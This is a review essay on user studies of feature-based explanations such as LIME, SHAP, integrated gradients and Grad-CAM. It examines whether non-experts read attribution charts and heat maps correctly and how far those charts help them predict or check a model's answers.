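In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) argue that Shapley values and minimal regions are meant to give different kinds of correct explanation. They use toy programs whose workings anyone can see. One scores film reviews, returning 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

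The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets a score of 0.9. Its minimal region is "very" and "good", the words in the rule the program applied. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very", although it isn't in the region, because Shapley values also take account of versions of the review with words missing. When "good" is missing, "nice" still produces a score of 0.7, but "very" has no effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the minimal region a pointwise explanation and the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation.

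Camburu and colleagues then give examples in which one kind of explanation works better than the other. A second review contains both "good" and "nice" and scores 0.7, with Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.4. A reader can't tell from these values alone whether the program needed both words or only one. The minimal region is "nice", which shows that the program could reach the same score without "good".

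In another example, a program is supposed to score only the taste of a beer. In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", "Tastes" together with either "amazing" forms a sufficient region. But the second "amazing" describes the smell. It counts towards taste only when the other words are hidden, because the program attaches each opinion to the nearest visible aspect. The Shapley values reflect this difference, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

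Sometimes neither explanation is adequate. A third program adds up its scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. In one review, the appearance is amazing, the smell is good and the taste is bad, so smell and taste cancel out. The minimal region contains only "amazing" and "appearance", so a reader would not learn that the program also used smell and taste. The Shapley values do include the other words, but they give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, as if smell mattered much more, when the program treats all three aspects equally.

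Camburu and colleagues suggest that showing both kinds of explanation might help. For the review with "good" and "nice", a reader could then conclude that "nice" was enough, and that "good" was redundant here but still matters to the program in general. They left it to later studies to test whether this helps users.

### Is a minimal region more direct?

Non-experts can understand a minimal region as showing which part of an image was enough for the prediction. Stating this takes fewer words than a full caption for a LIME weight or an integrated-gradients attribution, and one edited picture is enough to check it once we have chosen how to fill in the rest of the image. Covert and colleagues also think that non-technical users may find it simpler to learn that a few features dominated a prediction than to interpret a number for each feature. They cite psychological research in which people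 were more satisfied with explanations that named fewer causes, though people can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it.

But the short sentence doesn't convey degree, so the fur looks the same as a patch of wall that adds nothing. Readers may also conclude that only the ear mattered, unless they see the other regions too. Mothilal and colleagues describe adding degree by reporting how often the answer stays the same when the chosen features are fixed and the others vary, much like an anchor's precision. But the reader then has to know which variations the program tried.

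How direct an explanation is therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. LIME with a neighbourhood of single removals gives the effect of removing one patch as a number, which a minimal region doesn't. None of the three methods directly tells a borrower whether to borrow more.

Another argument for weights is that they are familiar. People often rank reasons, for instance when they say that rent mattered more than location in choosing a flat. Camburu and colleagues describe a small piece of evidence from Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP. Participants read about three people who scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned an amount equal to the highest score. All participants divided the 5 into 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give all 5 to the first person, and the minimal region would contain only that person.

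This suggests that dividing credit comes naturally to people, although Camburu and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee didn't report how many people took part or what instructions the participants received. The story was also about sharing money fairly rather than predicting what a model will do. If the second person had stayed at home, the group would still have earned 5, even though the participants gave that person 2.

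## Do non-experts read LIME and similar feature weights correctly?

The 2016 paper that introduced LIME included three experiments with people. All three tested whether the explanations helped with a task, and participants never had to say what a weight means.

Two of the experiments used the classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and relies on words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a second version after removing many such words by hand. The original was more accurate on newsgroup messages (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3 per cent against 69.0). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw six-word explanations from both classifiers for six messages, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment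 had 100 workers, and they were good at picking the right classifier, the second one, even though the original was more accurate on newsgroup messages.

Some workers saw words selected by LIME. Others saw words selected by a simpler method that deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, much like a search for a destroying region. Workers chose well with both methods, but better with LIME.

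In the second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw ten messages with ten words per explanation and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each of the first ten workers. Five new workers then repeated the task on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With the better way of choosing messages, three rounds removed about 200 words, and the classifiers improved on web pages the workers had never seen.

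These results are useful and come from real non-experts, but the workers only had to recognise words unrelated to religion. They did not need to know what the length of a bar meant.

The third and best-known experiment tested 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, so it did not involve non-experts. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They showed the students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of this change could come from looking at the same ten photographs twice, since no group looked again without explanations.

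Later studies asked people directly about the bars, or had them predict what the model would do.

### Which bar is longest?

Most people can find the most important feature in a simple bar chart. Xuan and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 79 per cent said they had no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. The model predicted a person's risk of disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body-mass index (BMI). One of the four explanations was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model. Participants judged statements about the chart as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". A typical statement was that the model uses all seven measurements and that glucose is the most important, and 68 per cent answered correctly.

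Even more participants, 85 per cent, were right with a diagram of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary. Only 53 per cent were right with a counterfactual explanation, and 50 per cent with the model's full structure. So the bar chart was fairly easy to read, though almost a third of the participants misjudged a statement that they could have checked against it.

This was an easier case than LIME. The models were a small decision tree and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, so the researchers could take the bars from the model itself instead of a surrogate. The bars also described the whole model, whereas a LIME chart describes one prediction, and its ranking of features can change with the next one.

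*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used LIME on data about wine and income, and SHAP on data about forests. Participants were recruited through Prolific and, before the experiment, had to answer simple questions about the screen, such as which two features were most important for the case shown. The study included 335 people and excluded another 165 who failed these questions. Its results therefore come from people who had already shown that they could read the display. The exclusions don't show that a third of people can't read bars of feature weights, because some of the questions were about other parts of the screen.

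Comparing bars across charts is harder. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 24 people saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. The participants were recruited through LinkedIn and all had experience with machine learning or data science, but 34 of the 46 were new to explanation methods. The SHAP software scaled each chart separately, so a bar could be long even if all the features in that chart contributed very little. Eight participants said this had misled them. LIME charts could mislead readers in the same way if each one is scaled separately.

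Jalali and colleagues also replaced feature names such as "crime rate" with F1 to F5, because people in an early trial had relied on what they thought the names meant instead of reading the explanation. Most other studies keep the real names, so some of their participants' correct answers may come from common sense.

Participants studied explanations for three low-price homes, then answered questions about two more, such as which features had the most influence and how a particular value affected the probability of "low price". They gained two points for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and got none for "I do not know". The average score was 11.42 with LIME and 13.73 with SHAP, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were poor judges of their own performance. Of 20 people asked to compare the two homes, 15 had found the first one harder, but none of those 15 answered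 the questions about the second one correctly. More confident people scored higher with SHAP, but confidence and scores were unrelated with LIME.

Even people who read a ranking correctly can misuse it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates from various subjects to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers. Some looked only at the importance bars, not the feature values. One predicted that a wine was type 1 if "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol. This rule can fail because importance depends on the feature values, so the same ranking can occur with either answer.

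### Adding up the colours

LIME weights can be positive or negative. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared two displays. One had signed bars, red for features that favoured type 1 and blue for features that favoured type 2. The other showed only the features that supported the AI's answer, as bars without a direction. With signed bars, all the students who were thinking aloud ended up comparing the total amount of red with the total amount of blue, often looking only at the longest bars. Without signs, they used several strategies, and some gave up on the explanation because it kept leading them to wrong answers.

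The online participants practised on ten cases with feedback. They then predicted the AI's answer for 18 cases with the bars visible and 18 without them, and later repeated the whole procedure. A comparison group never saw the bars. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Data and method | Never saw bars | Unsigned bars visible | Signed bars visible | Unsigned bars hidden | Signed bars hidden |
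|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, LIME | 68.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 73.7 | 79.7 |
| Wine, LIME | 61.3 | 65.4 | 83.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Forest, SHAP | 58.0 | 61.7 | 94.7 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

People can clearly use the signs. But signed bars almost reveal the answer, since the colour with the larger total usually matches it. The last two columns are a better test of what people had learned about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had trained with explanations did significantly better than the comparison group when tested without them. Their detailed results support this for only one of the six comparisons, the unsigned bars for wine. For the forest data, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 56.6 per cent without the signed bars.

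Adding up the bars is more justified for SHAP than for LIME, because LIME's total comes from the surrogate and may differ from the model's output. Accuracy with signed bars was lower for the two LIME datasets than for the SHAP dataset, possibly because the surrogate was sometimes wrong. But the data and one of the models also differed, so there could be other causes.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred the online participants' strategies from their predictions, without asking how they had reached them. They wrote a small program for each strategy the students had described and checked which program best matched each participant's predictions. With signed bars visible, the best match was always adding up. With unsigned bars, 22 to 35 per cent of the matches, depending on the data, were to a strategy that ignores the explanation, and 3 to 7 per cent were to the mistaken strategy that uses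 only the importance bars. The predictions of about 14 per cent of participants most resembled random answers. These figures are inferred from a model of human reasoning, so they are less certain than the accuracies in the table.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used the same programs in place of human participants to simulate experiments that would be expensive to run. In these simulations, LIME's signed bars helped slightly less than SHAP's. The researchers present the results as hypotheses for future studies.

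A weight's sign is harder to interpret when there are more than two possible answers. Jalali and colleagues point out that a LIME chart can show that a feature made "low price" less likely without showing whether "medium" or "high" became more likely. They asked participants whether a feature's value pushed a new home towards one class and away from another. Of the 22 people with SHAP, 14 answered wrongly and 4 didn't know. Of the 24 with LIME, 8 answered wrongly and 6 didn't know. Participants had to work out the answer from the explanations of other homes, so the question tested more than whether they could read a sign.

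### From one case to a general rule

A LIME or SHAP chart explains a single prediction. People who look at several charts start to infer how the model works in general, and they can easily overestimate how well they understand it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people think they understand how a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion with SHAP. Participants played a private lender who sees loan requests in a spreadsheet, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower will miss a payment. The average risk was 32 per cent. A cell was red if its value had raised the estimate for that request and blue if it had lowered it, and a stronger colour meant a larger effect. For one request, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate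 by 7 percentage points. Participants could load more requests or invent one and see what the AI predicted.

Forty people from a university mailing list did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 people from Prolific, all with at least an undergraduate degree, did it alone. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI (29 of the 40 and 68 of the 107). They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood which features mattered more, and a 7 meant they also understood the exact effects and how features interact.

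| When they rated their understanding | On a video call | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting eight of the AI's answers | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants got few right, averaging 2.85 out of eight on the video call and 2.66 online. Guessing would give 1.86. The online group ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any explanation.

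Chromik and colleagues show convincingly that people felt they understood more than they did. How much SHAP contributed to this is less clear. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 without explanations, and the rating rose by only 0.42 with them. No group took the test without having seen explanations, so we don't know whether SHAP helped people predict. The researchers also asked everyone to work out the AI's general behaviour from single cases, which a borrower with one chart might never try to do.

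Six of the people on video calls thought aloud, and their comments show how the generalising went wrong. They remembered fragments, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed. Some assumed that a feature's effect always goes in one direction, so if a few dependants lower the risk, more must lower it further. When they found a case that broke this pattern, they called the AI illogical. They all noticed that features interact, but often misjudged how much.

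LIME probably encourages the same mistake. Its charts for tables label each bar with a range, and Jalali and colleagues found that these ranges confused many people. For example, two homes might both be classed as "low price", one with the label "F1 between 0.26 and 0.36" and the other with "F1 below 0.26". A reader who takes these labels as rules about low-price homes will see a contradiction, but the software has only put the two homes in different bins. One participant couldn't understand why the same range appeared for homes in different classes. After the researchers explained that the effect depends on the other features, the participant understood but still said that it wasn't intuitive. A LIME label looks much like an anchor, but it comes with no claim about how often the rule holds.

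LIME's ranges helped when the question was only about F1. People with LIME then answered correctly more often than people with SHAP, who struggled to work out the value at which F1 started to matter.

Jalali and colleagues also showed participants one explained home from each of three price classes, then asked them to predict the model's answer for two new homes, both of which the model had misclassified. Participants got 20 of 48 predictions right with LIME and 15 of 44 with SHAP; guessing would get about a third right. After they had also seen explanations of misclassified homes and of other homes the model was unsure about, they got 31 of 48 right with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP. The two test homes stayed the same, so some of the gain may come from having thought about them before. More than three quarters of the participants said the first set of explanations hadn't given them enough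 information to judge a new home.

The participants had experience in machine learning, so complete beginners would probably not find the task easy. But among those who used LIME, the less experienced people scored higher than the more experienced ones, who often felt confident and answered faster.

### What should I change?

Xuan and colleagues' bar chart shows how much each measurement matters but not in which direction, so someone with a high predicted risk of disease can't learn from it how to lower that risk. They tested whether people understood this with the statement that, according to the model, a higher BMI and a higher insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The right answer was "cannot infer".

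Few participants chose the correct answer. With counterfactual explanations, 39 per cent recognised that the chosen statement went beyond the explanation. Xuan and colleagues don't give the percentage for the bar chart in their text, but their statistical model implies about 20 per cent, which is below chance. Participants who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly.

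People who did well on the statements that an explanation supported were no better than others at recognising the ones it didn't support. Across the study, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was the right answer four times. Some may have doubted that a researcher would ask a question with no answer. Others probably knew that a high BMI is a risk factor for diabetes and answered from that knowledge. Their answers could have been right about the model, but they hadn't learned them from the chart.

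It is unclear how far this carries over to LIME. A signed LIME bar does give a direction, so readers wouldn't have to invent one, but that could make them more likely to treat the bar as advice. Suppose a bar labelled "BMI above 32" points towards high risk. Its length reflects the average difference in the model's predictions between artificial patients with a BMI in that bin and those with a BMI outside it, and their other measurements vary too. The reader can't tell from it what the model would predict for this patient with a BMI of 31. They might still read the bar as a recommendation to lose weight, but none of these experiments tested whether readers of signed LIME bars do this.

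People have to act on explanations of this general kind. European financial law requires companies that recommend a life-insurance plan to give reasons based on the client's characteristics, so that the client can make a "fully informed decision". Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, examined whether this requirement helps clients of robo-advisers in France, which recommend such plans online. It may not, because a client who learns that age and income counted most towards a recommendation knows something about how the program reached it, but not whether the plan is good or what a different answer to the questionnaire would have changed. Bertrand and colleagues note that European data-protection law may require similar explanations from other important recommender systems.

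### Who knows about the second model?

None of these studies tested whether readers knew that a LIME weight comes from a surrogate model, how well that model fits, or how LIME made the variants of the input.

Some instructions suggested that the weights came from the model itself. Bin Rawshan and colleagues told participants that the signed bars show how much each feature contributes to the AI's prediction. For the wine and income data, the bars were LIME weights, which show how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's imitation of that prediction. A participant who believed the instructions and read the bars perfectly would have passed every check without learning that the surrogate existed. Jalali and colleagues likewise asked how a feature's value affects the model's probability, and scored the answers against the charts.

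In these studies, an answer is correct if it agrees with the chart and its caption. By that standard, many non-experts can read the ranking and the signs. Those findings should apply to LIME even where the study used SHAP or a transparent model, because the charts look much the same. The tendency to read too much into a chart probably applies to LIME too. In Xuan and colleagues' study, a badly fitting surrogate can't have caused that tendency, because there was no surrogate.

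A LIME explanation can also fit the model poorly. A reader could describe every bar correctly in one of Patel's poorly fitting explanations and still misunderstand the model.

Researchers could test for this with the kind of question Xuan and colleagues used. For the cat photograph, they could show participants the ear's bar of 0.14 and ask them to judge the statement "If you covered the ear, the cat score would fall by 0.14", for which the right answer is "cannot infer".

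## Do non-experts read integrated-gradients heat maps correctly?

An integrated-gradients map colours each pixel or word by its share of the difference between two of the model's scores. Researchers have mostly tested whether these maps help people with a task, such as predicting the model's answers or noticing its mistakes. Such tests give only indirect evidence about whether people read the maps correctly.

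### Learning a model from its maps

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers studied photographs alongside an image classifier's answers, and most also saw heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs, without maps. Each of the three rounds had five photographs to study and seven to predict, and workers could look back at the first five while predicting.

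The main result is a utility score, which is people's accuracy after studying with maps divided by their accuracy after studying without them. Colin and colleagues calculated it for each of the three rounds and combined the results into one score. In one task, people who had studied integrated-gradients maps predicted 71.1 per cent of the answers correctly on average, and people who had studied without maps predicted 61.6 per cent, which gives a utility of 1.15.

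Any coloured picture might make people look more carefully, even if it has nothing to do with the model. To check for this, one group studied uninformative maps, which mark whatever tends to catch the eye in a photograph. A program calculates these maps from the photograph without using the classifier.

The first of the three tasks used a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so the classifier has to rely on details such as the veins or the leaf's edge. The third used photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and a classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the classifier misclassified half of the photographs, so anyone who always named the right animal would score 50 per cent.

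| Maps people studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain slopes | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (slopes averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Integrated gradients clearly helped only with the leaves, where accuracy rose from 75.2 to 83.4 per cent. The gain for huskies and wolves was slightly larger, but with about 30 people in each group, it could be due to chance. Grad-CAM clearly helped with the huskies and wolves but not with the leaves. Of the methods in the table, only SmoothGrad clearly helped with both.

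Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the cue. Grad-CAM colours broad areas, so it shows snow that fills much of a photograph as one patch, while a plain gradient map breaks the snow into many small spots. But Grad-CAM is too coarse to show the thin veins of a leaf. The size of the cue may also explain the results for integrated gradients, since its maps tend to look scattered too.

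These gains come from a selected group. Before the experiment, all participants did a practice task with photographs of cats, in which they used heat maps to work out a classifier's rule. Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who failed this task, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check. The 723 people in the analysis had therefore already shown that they could learn from a heat map, so the utility scores may be too high for ordinary readers who have had no practice.

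### Where, but not what

None of the maps helped with the fox task. To find out why, Colin and colleagues compared the maps from all three tasks. The fox maps were no less faithful by the usual test of deleting the highest-ranked pixels, and no more complex as measured by their compressed file size.

The foxes stood out for how similar the coloured regions of the two classes looked. Colin and colleagues measured this with software that approximates human judgements of similarity, and found that the maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. If a map colours a fox's ear, the viewer knows where to look but not whether the classifier responds to a pointed tip or a broad base. The location is enough for snow and grass, because anyone can see how they differ.

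This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. People who studied the foxes without maps correctly predicted 58.8 per cent of the answers in both the first and third rounds, whereas people who studied the leaves without maps improved from 70.1 to 78.6 per cent. Fifteen photographs may have been too few to learn anything about how the classifier sorts foxes, with or without a map.

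### Models that defy common sense

People can often predict a good model's answer by working out the right answer themselves. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested what happens when this doesn't work. They used two language models that answer a question by picking out a piece of a Wikipedia passage. One usually gave sensible answers. They had trained the other to pick out the last word of the question from the passage. If the question is when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, this model should answer "recorded".

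On Mechanical Turk, 123 people predicted the models' answers, with either the ten highest-ranked words highlighted or no highlighting. After each prediction, they saw the model's actual answer. The table shows how often they were right, excluding each person's first 15 predictions, which were treated as practice.

| Model | No highlighting | Plain slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
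| Sensible | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Last word of the question | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Without highlighting, people predicted that the odd model would give the true answer in 48 per cent of cases, even though they had repeatedly seen its actual answers. Integrated gradients reduced this to 22 per cent and plain slopes to 6 per cent. Both kinds of highlighting helped people set their own beliefs aside, but integrated gradients helped less and took longer to work. With the practice predictions included, people predicted the odd model's answers correctly in only 34 per cent of cases with integrated gradients, against 64 per cent with plain slopes.

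The highlighting stayed visible while people made their predictions, and the highlighted words could include the answer itself. Some of the gain may therefore come from people choosing a highlighted word without understanding the model's rule.

In a second experiment, 48 other workers compared the highlighting from two models and chose the model they expected to do better. When one was the odd model, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 per cent with plain slopes, a difference that could be due to chance. González and colleagues then replaced the odd model with a sensible model that was clearly less accurate than the best one. Workers still chose correctly 85 per cent of the time with plain slopes, but only 52 per cent with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. About half of the comments on the integrated-gradients highlighting complained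 that it marked irrelevant words.

Those words may not have been a fault in the explanation. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients might have described the models more faithfully, and that an engineer might have used it better. The workers seem to have judged a model by whether it used the words they would have used. This works well for spotting an absurd model but is much less reliable for choosing between two reasonable ones.

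*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used models that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, a task about which people have few useful beliefs and which they get right only about 60 per cent of the time. Crowd workers spent 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's answer, then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in that answer without changing what the review said about the stay. They could see the confidence change as they typed. The training reviews also had the important words highlighted.

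Highlighting from LIME or integrated gradients did not help workers with BERT, a widely used language model. Those who had trained with it lowered the model's confidence in the test reviews no further than those who had trained without it, and they weren't clearly better at guessing the model's answers. More than 40 per cent of all edits fell on highlighted words, so people do seem to have used the highlighting to decide what to change.

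Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this inference can be wrong, though it is a natural one. Arora and colleagues also trained a simple model to imitate BERT on reviews in general. Workers who saw this model's weights, along with a list of the words that had the largest ones, could manipulate BERT effectively. This doesn't prove that workers had misread the highlighting, because a general list is also easier to apply to a new review than 20 separate sets of highlighted words.

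### Checking the AI's work

People often see a heat map beside a model's answer and have to decide whether to accept the answer. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most workers also saw a guess from a neural network that is about as good at this as people are.

Some participants saw the network's guess with an integrated-gradients map and a short guide to reading it. Two other groups saw guesses from the same network with faulty maps. One set came from a different network, which had learned to use the brightness of the background. The other set was random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

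| What people saw with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| The network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| The guess and its integrated-gradients map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The guess and a map from the other network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The guess and random blobs | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The network's guesses helped, but none of the maps made a clear difference. Another group saw no maps but was told that the AI was called Pat and, like every teammate, wasn't perfect. That group's average error was also 8.0 years. With about 83 people in each group, Chu and colleagues had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

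Faulty maps didn't clearly make people trust the network less. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's age guesses were to the network's. One person who saw random blobs wrote that the AI "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right.

That person read the map well enough to see that something was wrong, and accepting a plausible guess anyway isn't a misreading. A rating of 4.71 out of 7 for blobs that mostly missed the face is harder to defend. But the survey item combined two questions, how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so some people may only have meant that the blobs were easy to see.

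Clearer maps can even make people less careful. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with 136 people recruited on Prolific. Each participant read eight questions, each with a passage and the AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Four of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the 15 words that integrated gradients ranked highest. Others saw words that people had highlighted earlier in the study to justify their own answers. Pafla and colleagues told everyone that the explanations came from an AI.

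| What people saw with the answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 95 of 120 |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 |
| Words highlighted by people | 92 of 128 |
| Only the answer highlighted in the passage | 86 of 120 |

On a five-point scale, participants rated the human highlighting 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients, and they needed less time with it. But they didn't judge more accurately with it. Accuracy was highest with integrated gradients, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Across the groups, people who trusted the AI more and found the explanations more helpful tended to judge worse. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the less helpful highlighting made people check the answers more thoroughly. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, far more than usual, so distrust helped more here than it normally would.

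They also tested explanations written by ChatGPT, but on different questions, so the results don't show whether these explanations are better or worse than integrated gradients. People made 81 correct judgements out of 120 with ChatGPT's explanations and 87 out of 120 on the same questions without any, a difference that again could be due to chance. They told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. ChatGPT had no access to the workings of the model that gave the answer, so it could argue for the answer but couldn't describe how the model had reached it.

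Pafla and colleagues noticed that they, too, had judged the machine-made highlighting by whether it matched what they would have highlighted. They call this explanation confirmation bias. It would account for the complaints about irrelevant words in González and colleagues' experiment. It is also a serious problem for reading an attribution correctly, because the map is meant to show what the model used, even when a person would use something else.

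### Coloured words

Integrated gradients did best of the seven methods that *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared on text, using 800 workers on a Japanese platform. The workers saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words that a method ranked highest, with dots in place of the rest. They had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, or which of four topics a news article was about. Five workers judged each text, which counted as recognised if their most common answer was right.

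Workers recognised 74 of 100 film reviews and 79 of 100 news articles from five words picked by integrated gradients. They recognised 25 reviews and 46 articles from five random words, and 30 reviews and 33 articles from five words picked by LIME. Plain gradients did about as well as integrated gradients on the film reviews (75) but worse on the news articles (65).

So integrated gradients is good at finding words that reveal what a text is about. But the workers never saw an attribution, and they guessed the true label from the words alone, which didn't require thinking about the model. The task resembles a test of whether a few words are enough for a person to guess the label, which is closer to the idea of a sufficient region than to anything integrated gradients is meant to show.

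Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with texts that the model had misclassified. For the news articles, workers who saw five words chosen by integrated gradients recognised the true topic in 50 of 100 cases, compared with at most 29 for any other method. Lu and colleagues count this in favour of integrated gradients, but it could also be a weakness, since words that point to the true topic may do little to explain why the model chose a different one.

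For 28 of the 100 film reviews, workers judged the review correctly from a short list of integrated-gradients words but failed with a longer one. In one negative review, "problem" was among the first words and revealed the answer, but workers got it wrong when the list grew to 20 words. Lu and colleagues think that words such as "well" misled them. A reader who sees a fully coloured text has to weigh all these words at once.

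The words can also distort how people read the colours. Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, found that a word's length and position affect how important people think it is, so two words with the same colour can seem unequally important. Lu and colleagues cite a later experiment by some of the same researchers, in which neighbouring words also had an effect. These distortions affect even the simplest judgement people can make from a coloured text, which is which word counted more, and they should affect LIME and integrated gradients alike.

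### When the measures disagree

A map can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings, their performance on a task and seven mathematical measures. They analysed the answers of 166 people from Prolific, all graduates in information or communication technology, though about half had no experience with heat maps. The study tested maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, but not integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain slope map that keeps only positive signals and mostly shows edges.

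For each of 12 classes, such as a kind of animal or object, participants saw three photographs with their heat maps. They estimated how often the classifier is right about that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

| Maps | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong predictions | Mathematical measures on which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
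| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 |

Participants were about equally satisfied with LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and trusted them about equally. Grad-CAM led to the best estimates, while guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical measures. Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from the display, because Kares and colleagues drew its colours over the clearly visible photograph. The photograph was only faintly visible in the LIME maps and absent from the guided backpropagation maps, although all participants could see the original just above the map.

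Kares and colleagues also checked whether maps with better mathematical scores led to better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. They did for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation when the measure was how much of the map's colour fell on the object. But on several other measures, people made worse estimates from maps with better scores. With LIME, for example, this happened on a common test of faithfulness, which adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred photograph and measures how quickly the classifier's score rises.

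Different measures also conflict in the experiments with integrated gradients. In the two tasks where maps helped Colin and colleagues' participants, some of the methods that the deletion test rated most faithful were among the least useful to people. In results that Lu and colleagues collected from earlier research, LIME ranked first on two automatic measures of word importance, but it ranked last in their own experiment. Pafla and colleagues' participants rated integrated gradients least helpful but made their best judgements with it. These measures can't replace one another, and none directly tests whether people know what the map means.

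People's own impressions of how well they understand the maps are especially unreliable. After reading the instructions and trying two examples, 96 per cent of Kares and colleagues' participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. The participants then got between 37 and 40 per cent of their predictions wrong, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

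### What nobody asked

None of these experiments tested whether lay readers know what the baseline is, or that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. Researchers usually told participants only that the coloured parts were most important to the model. The quiz in Colin and colleagues' experiment included questions on whether the AI makes mistakes and whether participants could look back at the training examples.

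Kares and colleagues came closest to testing how people read a map. Before they could start, participants had to answer three multiple-choice questions, including one on what the bright or coloured areas mean. Another asked what it suggests if a map highlights the background. The answer counted as correct was that the classifier isn't performing well and is using irrelevant features. But a map can't show how well a classifier performs, so participants who passed this question had accepted a conclusion that the map doesn't support. For example, a classifier that looks for snow can be right about nearly every husky and wolf, as long as the wolves are pictured in snow.

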